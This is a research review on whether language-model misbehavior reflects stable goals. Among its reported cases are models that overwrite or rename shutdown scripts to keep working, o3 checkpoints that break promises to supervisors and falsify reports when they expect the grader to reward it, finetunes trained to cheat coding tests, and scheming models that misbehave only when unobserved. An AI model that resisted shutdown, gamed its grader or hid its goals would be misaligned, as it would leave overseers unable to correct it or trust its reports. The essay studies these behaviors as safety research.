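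A longer reply to RobertM, written in defense of the paper, supported the inference by arguing that copies of a model are less likely to work towards the same bad end if its wrong goals vary between runs. The reply classed the failures of deceptive schemers, which are models that conceal a wrong goal until they can safely act on it, as bias because a schemer consistently achieves an outcome that its developers do not want. RobertM instead expects such a model to look friendly but "incoherent" while researchers are measuring it.

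A model can pursue a goal consistently even though its misbehavior varies across tests. Suppose a scheming model misbehaves only when it believes that nobody will notice. It behaves consistently in that situation, but if only a few tests create it, the misbehavior will be rare, and a measure that pools all the tests will count most of it as variance.

Variation can also serve a goal directly. Another commenter gives the example of games in which the best strategy is to randomize, such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any pattern. Exam questions and software repairs seldom reward unpredictability, so this is a poor explanation for the errors Hägele and colleagues measured. But the example does show that variation alone doesn't rule out a goal.

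Inconsistent failure is still some evidence against the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A commenter who partly defends the paper argues that a highly capable model with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it, and so would do much the same thing each time. A model that picked a new goal at random for each run would be unstable, because any lapse of memory during a long task could lead it to pick another. The same commenter considers inconsistent failure "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

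*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that inconsistent errors in long tasks mostly happen because the model loses track of something important it read early on. If so, repeating that information just before the decision should correct the error. Other failures might disappear if the model can ask for missing information. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with the model's values. The post proposes these tests but does not run them.

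### Why a more reliable model can look less coherent

Graham and colleagues raised a more technical objection, which concerns the results for model size. When each sample is a single letter, the three quantities have simple approximations. Let $p_c$ be the share of samples that give the correct answer, $p_m$ the share that give the model's most common answer, and $L$ a constant. Then

$$\text{Error}\approx(1-p_c)L,\qquad \text{Bias}^2\approx(p_m-p_c)L,\qquad \text{Variance}\approx(1-p_m)L$$

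Suppose a model answers a question correctly in eight samples out of nine. Its most common answer is the correct one, so $p_c$ and $p_m$ are both 8/9. The bias is zero, the variance and the error are both $L/9$, and error-incoherence is 1, the maximum. A second model gives the same wrong answer in eight samples and the correct answer in one, so $p_m$ is 8/9 but $p_c$ is 1/9. The variance is still $L/9$, but the error is $8L/9$, so error-incoherence is 0.125.

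The two models depart from their usual answers equally often. The second gets a lower score only because it makes eight times as many errors. In one sense, the first model's score is fair, because all its errors are departures from its usual answers, and a majority vote over several samples would remove them. But it would be odd to call that model a hot mess when it is nearly always right. A model whose nine samples are spread evenly over three options scores 0.940, which is lower than the first model's score.

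The same thing happens when the measure combines many questions. Error-incoherence is then roughly the number of samples that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, on a test of 100 questions, a small model might always give the same wrong answer to each of 50 questions and be right 80% of the time on the other 50. In an average pass through the test, it makes 60 errors, of which 10 are departures, so it scores 0.17. A larger model always solves 45 of the 50 questions that the small model always got wrong, gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the remaining five, and is right 90% of the time on the other 50. It makes 10 errors, of which five are departures. Its score is 0.5, about three times the small model's, even though it departs from its usual answers half as often.

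Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which rises as they spread more evenly over the options
- how often two samples for the same question disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and on GPQA, all four measures were lower in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. But error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. On these tests, larger models therefore contradicted themselves less, and the apparent increase in incoherence came from the choice of measure.

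Graham and colleagues somewhat overstate the original claim, since Hägele and colleagues wrote that the effect of model size depends on the experiment. Graham and colleagues' objection also leaves the main finding about reasoning length largely intact. The arithmetic raises error-incoherence when accuracy improves, but the models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning, and about equally accurate in the two halves of the median split. Hägele and colleagues' two replies respond to RobertM and do not cover this objection.

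### Asking the same question twenty times

Graham and colleagues also wrote their own test of 175 questions, meant to rule out ambiguity and indifference as explanations for conflicting answers. The questions are short, and each has either high stakes or a clear right response. In one, a user who has drunk four beers wants to hear that it is fine to drive home. Others concern the model's tools, its goals and what it would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. The answers are open-ended, so a model can answer that a question is unclear, and giving that answer every time counts as consistent.

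They asked each model each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers into groups, so that answers in different groups took incompatible positions. The spread of the answers is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. The unit is the nat. If all 20 answers agree, the spread is 0, one dissenting answer makes it 0.20, and an even split between two positions makes it 0.69.

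The 16 frontier models, which ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats. A model would score about that if one of its 20 answers took a different position from the rest on 30% of the questions, and all 20 agreed on the other 70%. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Narrow finetunes, which are models trained further on a small, specialized set of examples, did far worse. The ones Graham and colleagues tested were all based on GPT-4.1, and the spread of their answers was 0.10 to 0.85 nats larger. The worst, which had been trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question.

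The choice of grader probably matters little, since a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with Opus 92% of the time on whether a set of answers contained one position or several. The questions matter more, because developers deliberately train their models to give certain answers to many of them, which probably helps the frontier models. Graham and colleagues stress that their test detects only glaring contradictions, so a model could score well without being coherent. A good score does suggest that some of the inconsistency other researchers found in frontier models came from ambiguous questions or from options between which the models had no real preference.

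### Unstable stand-ins for misaligned models

Several of these finetunes are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to show a fault so they can study it. The insecure-code model is a well-known example because its narrow training also led it to express hostile attitudes on unrelated subjects. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI that pursues a wrong goal.

If a model's answers contradict each other, it may be unclear which goal to attribute to it. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model who it was, its 20 answers gave five incompatible identities. When asked about unintended goals, it professed a drive for power in one answer and a wish to make the world better in another. Another model was finetuned on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Its creators reported that it took on Hitler's persona, but it was as likely to answer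 "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. That looks more like a strong association with a name than a stable identity.

Researchers usually evaluate model organisms by how often they give misaligned answers. A rate of 40% could come from a model that has one wrong goal and reveals it in some answers, or from a model that keeps switching between incompatible characters. The two might need different safeguards. A monitor that detects the second model by its erratic behavior could miss a model that pursues one hidden goal.

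Lost ability may have contributed to the contradictions in the worst cases. The insecure-code model lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and another finetune, trained to exploit flawed measures of success, lost 20. Most of the others lost no measurable ability but still contradicted themselves more than the frontier models did. Incoherence can also be avoided. When Graham and colleagues trained two politically slanted models on an equal mix of slanted and ordinary examples, their coherence returned to normal, though there were few trials.

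The LessWrong post *Narrow finetuning is different* also advises caution in generalizing from such models but says some of them can be useful. A future scheming model might itself be fragile, and its tendencies might show in situations unrelated to scheming. If so, a model organism with the same weaknesses would be realistic.

### Separating formats before measuring variance

None of these measures yet shows whether a model's inconsistency follows the prompt. Graham and colleagues looked into this with 20 further questions, mostly factual. They asked each one neutrally and in two other framings, with 20 samples of each. They then split the total spread into two parts:

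$$H(G)=H(G\mid V)+I(G;V)$$

$G$ is the group an answer belongs to and $V$ is the framing. The first part, $H(G\mid V)$, is the average spread among answers to a single framing. The second, $I(G;V)$, is the extra spread from pooling the answers to all three framings.

The frontier models had a total spread below 0.08 nats, and each took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. The two least coherent finetunes never took a single position on any question. In the models with appreciable spread, the spread within framings was several times as large as the spread between them, so most of their self-contradiction did not depend on a change of framing.

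The framings changed more than format, however. One offered the model a tip, another threatened it, and others specified whether the user was an expert or whether the conversation was a safety evaluation. An agent with stable goals might reasonably respond to some of these cues. The split would work equally well for layout changes. It matters because a failure that one format reliably produces can look random when formats are pooled.

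Two hypothetical agents should never delete a certain file. Users give them the task in ten formats, each equally often. The first agent always deletes the file under one format and never under the other nine. The second deletes it in a random 10% of runs, whatever the format. A deletion counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and the error measure is ordinary squared error.

| | Always fails in one format | Fails at random in all formats |
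|---|---|---|
| Error, formats pooled | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias², formats pooled | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance, formats pooled | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence, formats pooled | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Within-format variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Between-format variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence in the first agent's bad format | 0 | 0.90 |

With the formats pooled, the agents look identical, and both seem to be failing erratically. With the format held fixed, the first agent's failure is pure bias. If $p_f$ is the chance of failure under format $f$ and $\bar p$ is the average over formats, the pooled variance splits as follows:

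$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\left[p_f(1-p_f)\right]}_{\text{within formats}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f(p_f)}_{\text{between formats}}$$

Hägele and colleagues' calculation of error-incoherence for GPQA and MMLU corresponds to the pooled rows, with sets of worked examples in place of formats. They also counted how often the majority answer changed between sets, but with three samples per set, it could often change by chance alone. Their design could still reveal a very reliable trigger. If a model failed a question in three of its 30 samples, all from the same set of examples, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because three random failures would all fall in the same set only about once in 400 cases.

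The first agent's failure could come from a context-bound goal, which would make the hot mess interpretation badly wrong. It could also come from a misreading that the one format always causes. Consistent errors can be misleading, as with the small Qwen model that chose whichever investment came first. At the two-year deadline, its error-incoherence is 0.5 with the orders pooled and 0 in the order where it always fails, but its errors in that order came from following position rather than any evident goal. Holding the format fixed can therefore show that a failure is systematic, but researchers also have to vary the payoffs within that format to find out whether the failure serves a goal.

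## Do models respond to payoffs when the presentation is controlled?

To find out whether a model's behavior serves a goal, researchers have to change the payoffs while keeping the presentation the same. Few experiments do this completely, and the ones that come close give mixed results. Models mostly ignore tips and prizes promised in a prompt, but some respond strongly to goals the prompt gives them, or to what they learned in training about which behavior is rewarded.

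### Comparing payoff effects with format effects

In the basic experiment, researchers write two prompts that differ only in the payoff, then repeat the pair in several formats. Let $r_f^{\text{low}}$ and $r_f^{\text{high}}$ be how often the model takes some action under format $f$ when the payoff is low and when it is high. The payoff effect in that format is

$$\Delta_f=r_f^{\text{high}}-r_f^{\text{low}}$$

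The format spread is the gap between the highest and lowest rates across formats when the payoff stays the same. It is a useful baseline for judging the effect of a payoff because the payoff usually has to be written into the prompt, and the added words can affect a model in ways unrelated to their meaning.

Suppose that, in one prompt layout, a model finishes a tedious task 50% of the time for a low payoff and 60% of the time for a high one. If other layouts of the low-payoff prompt give rates between 49% and 52%, the format spread is 3 points. Changing the layout then has much less effect than the 10-point difference, so the payoff probably caused it. But if those rates run from 38% to 63%, the spread is 25 points and the same difference is uninformative, because two layouts picked at random would differ by at least 10 points 36% of the time if rates were spread evenly over that range.

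Testing both payoffs in every format can fix the experiment, because each comparison then uses a single format. Here are two hypothetical models with the same 25-point spread and the same average payoff effect.

| Format | Low payoff (both models) | High payoff, steady model | Effect | High payoff, erratic model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 48% | +10 | 68% | +30 |
| 2 | 45% | 54% | +9 | 35% | −10 |
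| 3 | 50% | 60% | +10 | 60% | +10 |
| 4 | 57% | 68% | +11 | 52% | −5 |
| 5 | 63% | 73% | +10 | 88% | +25 |
| Average | 50.6% | 60.6% | +10 | 60.6% | +10 |

An experimenter who tried only format 3 could not tell these models apart. The steady model gains about 10 points in every format, and the standard error of its average effect is 0.3 points. The erratic model's standard error is 7.9 points, so its average effect could easily be due to the choice of formats. In two formats, a higher payoff makes the erratic model less likely to finish, which is hard to reconcile with having the payoff as a goal. Evidence for such a goal therefore requires the effect to have the same direction in every format. If the payoff had no effect, all five differences would be in the predicted direction in only one of 32 experiments on average.

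Estimating each rate also requires many samples. With 100 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from sampling alone.

### Tips and threats

Money is the simplest payoff to put in a prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested a suggestion from a social media post that models give better answers when offered a tip. They ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or judging grammar. Some prompts ended with the promise of a tip for a perfect response, and others with a statement that there would be no tip. Separately, they varied the output format, using options such as a Python list, JSON and XML.

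| Accuracy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip not mentioned | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "Won't tip" | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |
| Range across output formats | 41.8–46.1% | 53.7–57.7% | 56.2–68.8% | 73.2–79.6% |

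For GPT-3.5, the five tip conditions differed by 0.3 points and the output formats by 6.4. (Asking for XML also changes what the model has to produce, so this spread is wider than a pure change of layout might give.)

A $10 tip raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy by almost 11 points, well over its format spread of about 4. But $1,000 helped less than $1, and rephrasing the question as a command raised accuracy by nearly 8 points with no money involved. In the two larger Llama models, accuracy fell with every increase in the tip. A model that wanted money should not do worse as the offer grows, unless it finds large offers less believable. Salinas and Morstatter used only one output format for the tip prompts in their main experiment, so it doesn't show whether the effect would have the same direction in other formats.

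Offering money or threatening punishment did not improve performance in a test of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. According to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), both kinds of prompt raised the motivation that the model reported before a task, but its score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01 with money and 4.99 with punishment. A model's reported motivation is evidently a poor guide to its performance.

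Some verbal incentives fail simply because they give the agent little reason to change course. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found almost no effect in four tasks where the incentive only restated or multiplied an objective the agent already had. If a sales agent already aims to sell as much as possible, doubling the value of every sale doesn't change the best sales pitch. The paper contrasts these cases with incentives that change the scoring itself, such as subtracting an expected penalty from the agent's payoff in a bargaining task. An experimenter therefore has to check that a change in payoffs would alter the best action, or at least make extra effort worthwhile, before counting a lack of response as evidence against a goal.

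### Offering models what they prefer

Dollars may be the wrong payoff to offer a language model. Zhou and Ackerman instead offered each model outcomes from its own ranking, which they had obtained by fitting utilities to its choices. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt had two versions, both saying that a sponsor would fund an outcome as the prize for the winning text. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. For example, one version might promise to save 60 humans and the other a single jellyfish.

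Three other models then judged which text was better without seeing the prize. Of the 8,400 pairs, 4,535 ended in a tie. Among the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. If each tie counts as half a win, the advantage shrinks to roughly half a percentage point. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

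The same judges could detect better work on the same tasks. Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize fixed, at a healthcare program in a children's hospital, and added an appeal to try as hard as possible. Texts written with the appeal won 76.8% of comparisons, and the improvement was statistically reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model a "world-class" writer or translator instead of a "skilled" one produced a win rate of 61.2%. This wording didn't change the payoff, but its effect was about nine times as large as that of the preferred prize.

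The appeals also show that the models had room to improve, so a ceiling on writing quality does not explain why the prizes failed. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays made no difference. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce more wins. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, which leaves open a small effect for extreme prizes, but win rates did not rise steadily across the other pairs.

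Zhou and Ackerman used one standard prompt per task and did not repeat the comparison in other layouts. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the prizes had little effect with those prompts, but weaker evidence about how the same models would respond with other prompts.

### Absent motivation or an incredible offer?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate a model, so seemingly misaligned ones are not necessarily a safety concern. But a model could want an outcome and not believe the offer. A real sponsor would be unlikely to save a thousand lives because a chatbot wrote the best essay. Three of the four prompts also described the competition as a blind evaluation, which might suggest to a model that it was a test with no real prize.

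One result counts against this explanation. When the prize was something harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no stated prize. A model that dismissed every prize as fiction would have no obvious reason to write worse for a harmful one. However, developers train models to avoid contributing to harm, so a model may react to a harmful prize even if it doesn't believe the prize is real. Also, only one of the two prompts mentioned a sponsor.

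A model might also believe the offer and care about the outcome, yet work equally hard whatever is offered. Developers train models to do good work on whatever task they receive, and a strong disposition to do so could outweigh the effect of a prize. The model's preferences might then affect which task it picks but not how well it does it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models' choices of task did reflect their preferences.

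The result therefore undermines the inference that a model will try to bring about an outcome with a high fitted utility, but it does not show that the models have no goals. Testing whether disbelief explains the result requires a payoff that the model accepts as real.

### Changing what a model believes about rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The researchers changed the model's beliefs and kept the prompt the same. Models sometimes treat a payoff stated in a prompt as a trap. In one example the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 recognized a prompt about a grader's preferences as a test and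 wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Their blog post about the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), argues that such prompts can sometimes detect reward-seeking but cannot measure it reliably.

To instill a belief, the researchers trained a model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that presented a false claim as true. The documents described what people and graders rewarded, never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy the behavior. An early version of the method failed because models generalized from one authority to another. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they then trained it on documents saying that European law favored a coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

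The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents state that the grader rewards some behavior and the leadership wants the opposite. In the other copy, the two trade places. Both copies then receive identical prompts, so no difference in layout can explain a difference between them. If $R_1$ is the rate of the behavior in the copy that expects the grader to reward it, and $R_2$ is the rate in the other copy, the measure is

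$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate already near 0% or 100% cannot move many percentage points, even if the belief has a strong influence.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Measured in log-odds, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 between the two checkpoints. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports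 showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents. Reading that the grader rewarded task completion changed its behavior little, while reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. This is what we would expect if the model already assumed that completing the task earned the reward.

The effect also appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership more than the early checkpoint did, although the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The method also identified models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests.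 In one such model, based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model's behavior can follow payoffs. It also comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. But payoff-following is not always reassuring, because the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

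This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues did not test whether layout changes would affect the same choices. Training on the documents may have altered more than the intended belief. The researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the model had not adopted the belief. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues reward to protect some other goal.

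### Pursuing an assigned goal

Most agents get their goals from a prompt, so it also matters how steadily they pursue an aim that someone else has set. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* gave eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained random error. The score compares a model's actual result with what it could have achieved:

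$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

The researchers tested each skill separately, for instance by asking a model only to find a block's height, to estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm. If it builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

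Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's longer transcript did not cause this drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a worse tower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which the paper considers notable because models are generally so sensitive to prompts. The paper suggests that how fully a model pursues an assigned goal is a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks involved blocks and used the same style of interface, so the result is only weak evidence that the ranking would hold under a different layout. Most of the models tested date from 2024.

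The researchers also tried encouraging and discouraging the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, though not nearly to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The effect of the discouraging prompt is hard to interpret, because an agent with a goal has a good reason to stop measuring if the answer really doesn't matter.

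### Weighing a goal against a harm

In many safety tests, a model can preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) varied both the goal and the harm for one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It combined 14 goals, ranging from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, with 18 harms, ranging from leaking a meeting schedule to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

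They first asked the model which of two lost goals would be worse, and separately which of two harms would be worse. From these answers they gave each goal $g$ an importance score $G_g$ and each harm $h$ a severity score $H_h$. Only then did they use the model's choices in all 252 conflicts, with five wordings of the question and both orders of the options. For each conflict they calculated the margin $D_{gh}$, the log-odds that the model would choose the harm over losing the goal, and fitted the rule

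$$D_{gh}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G_g-\beta_H H_h$$

Under this rule, a more important goal makes the model more willing to do harm, and a more severe harm makes it less willing. The effect of the goal is the same whatever the harm, and vice versa. The rule explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that were not used to fit it, while importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. It did almost as well on conflicts with goals or harms that were absent from the fitting data. Allowing the effect of a goal to depend on the harm explained little more of the variation.

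Unlike the studies of position bias in judge models, this design estimates the payoffs separately from the choices they are meant to explain. The questions used to compute the scores never set a goal against a harm, yet the scores predicted how the model would trade one for the other. Presentation also had little effect on the scores, since leaving out any one wording or reversing the option order left the rankings of goals and harms almost unchanged (a correlation of at least 0.96).

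The rule left a substantial share, 44%, unexplained. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and each harm raised the explained share to 81%, so much of what the rule missed came from features of particular goals and harms that the two scores did not capture.

### The same order at a different level

Jaipersaud and Creager then rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios. The model became much less willing to do harm, and the margins in the two presentations were related by

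$$D_{\text{scenario}}\approx-7.53+1.10\,D_{\text{short}}$$

Subtracting the constant, 7.53, from the log-odds divides the odds of choosing the harm by nearly 1,900. Three made-up conflicts show what this does to the model's choices.

| Margin in the short prompt | Chance of choosing harm | Margin in the scenario | Chance of choosing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 5 | 99.3% | −2.0 | 12% |
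| 0 | 50% | −7.5 | 0.05% |

Changing the presentation reverses a nearly certain choice in the middle conflict, but the conflicts keep their order and the distances between them hardly change. Someone who saw only the middle conflict might conclude that the model had no preference. The earlier choice model produces this overall pattern when a presentation adds a large bias but leaves the weight on the payoffs about the same. An agent with preferences and a strong sensitivity to format would behave this way. If the presentation had erased the preferences, the slope would be near zero and the old order would no longer predict the new one.

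The data are more scattered than the fitted line suggests. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, so a fair number of conflicts changed position. A fictional scenario also changes the content as well as the format, and an agent might reasonably become more cautious once a conflict involves named people and a specific workplace. A stable order also doesn't prove that the model cares about the outcomes. It may have learned from its training text that some words describe worse things than others, and apply that ranking whenever someone asks. On Dennett's view, even a ranking this shallow could justify attributing a preference to the model if it reliably predicted choices in new situations. However, these tests do not show whether the model would find another way to protect a goal if the obvious one were blocked.

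With the scenario held fixed, changing the response format also changed the harm rate a great deal. The model's probability of choosing harm was 38% when it picked between two labels. It described a harmful action in 48% of free-text answers, and took one in 74% of cases when it had to answer by calling a tool. A safety test that used only one of these formats could therefore misjudge the harm rate in another by as much as 36 points. A ranking of which conflicts are most dangerous would probably carry over better, though Jaipersaud and Creager report the correlation only for the change from short prompt to scenario.

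A low rate of harm can also have little to do with the model's preferences. In a simulated mailbox where the model had to find the relevant emails itself, it did harm in only 2.8% of runs. This was mostly because it never reached either outcome in 84% of runs, not because it refused.

Another of their experiments shows how a small bias could turn into an action. The model first answered a conflict with a single letter, then had to call either a harmful tool or a refusal tool. Sometimes the researchers supplied the letter, including letters the model would rarely have chosen. The model called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. Knowing the particular conflict as well as the letter barely improved predictions of which tool it called. The payoffs influenced which letter the model chose, but hardly mattered once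 a letter was in the transcript. If the order of the options changed the letter, it would almost always change the action too.

All of these figures come from one open-weight model from 2024, and the researchers assigned its goals in the prompt. Other models may weigh payoffs quite differently. Even within one o3 training run, changing the grader's supposed wishes shifted one checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking by almost five times as many percentage points as another's.

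## What does it show when a clearer prompt removes a harmful action?

A goal given in a prompt can conflict with another instruction in the same prompt. When a model does something harmful in such a test, researchers often make the instructions clearer and run the test again. If the harm stops, that does not by itself show that the model had only misunderstood what people wanted, because a clearer prompt can change several things at once, and a model with an aim of its own might also obey a clear order.

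### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known dispute of this kind began with experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of math problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway, for instance by overwriting the shutdown script.

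*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when given no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

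Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, presumably because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, models resisted up to 97% of the time.

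Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of the test, mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting tasks until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers together, so an early shutdown would waste its work. On its third request, it was told that the next request would shut it down. The team tried four sets of instructions and ran each 1,000 times.

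| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and the model should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the operators will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |

The 7% overstates Gemini's defiance, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next task as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save them, as a conscientious worker might. Under the second set of instructions, however, it sometimes renamed the shutdown script or tried to remove the script's permission to run, which is harder to excuse.

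Under the second set of instructions, Gemini's written reasoning before each failure mentioned a need to finish the task, or at least to save its progress. The reasoning also often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, in 33% of failures under the first set of instructions and 89% under the second. As a share of all episodes, failures with this suggestion fell from about 31% to 14%, so most of the failures that the advance warning eliminated were ones without it.

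The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance. It saw the test as evidence of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, but thought it gave little evidence that models value their own survival. The two clearest sets of instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The team did not claim that these instructions would work everywhere, and it accepted that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain.

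Besides changing the order of priorities, the third set of instructions advised Gemini to keep requesting tasks. The team added this because Gemini had sometimes made no request, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply. The team also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its test and found them less effective than the ones it had written. It did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

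### What a strong order can hide

The threat to wipe the model should have triggered any wish it had to survive. But compliance was already at 100%, and a strong order can keep a weaker motive from affecting behavior.

Suppose, in the choice model from earlier, that the order raises the log-odds of complying to 10 and the threat lowers them by 2. Compliance would then fall from 99.995% to 99.97%, and 1,000 episodes would most likely still contain no resistance. Under the second set of instructions, where compliance was 84%, the same threat would halve it to 42%. The team added the threat only to the clearest instructions, where an effect of this size would have been almost impossible to detect.

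A control experiment tested the survival explanation better. It used the original instructions but asked for a shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. A goal of continuing to run should have made them resist here too, but a goal of finishing the task gave them no reason to once they had submitted their answers.

The control also changed the consequences of shutdown. Shutdown stops a model from completing an unfinished task but doesn't affect a finished one, and the models' behavior changed accordingly. The comparison is imperfect because the late shutdown came as an instruction instead of a warning about the next command. Still, it suggests that the original resistance served the goal the user had assigned.

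Palisade's interpretation is similar. The title of its paper attributes resistance to incomplete tasks, and a member of the team later wrote that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. The researcher also argued that someone can always find a prompt that eliminates a given behavior, so a successful fix reveals little about why the behavior occurred. By the same reasoning, it matters how hard researchers had to search for a prompt that produced the behavior. Palisade reportedly found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

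### Does obedience rule out instrumental reasoning?

In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that the team had asked the wrong question. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model might conclude through instrumental reasoning that it should avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The model could still obey an explicit order because it gives the order more weight. On this account, the clearer prompt outweighed the model's reasoning rather than correcting a misunderstanding.

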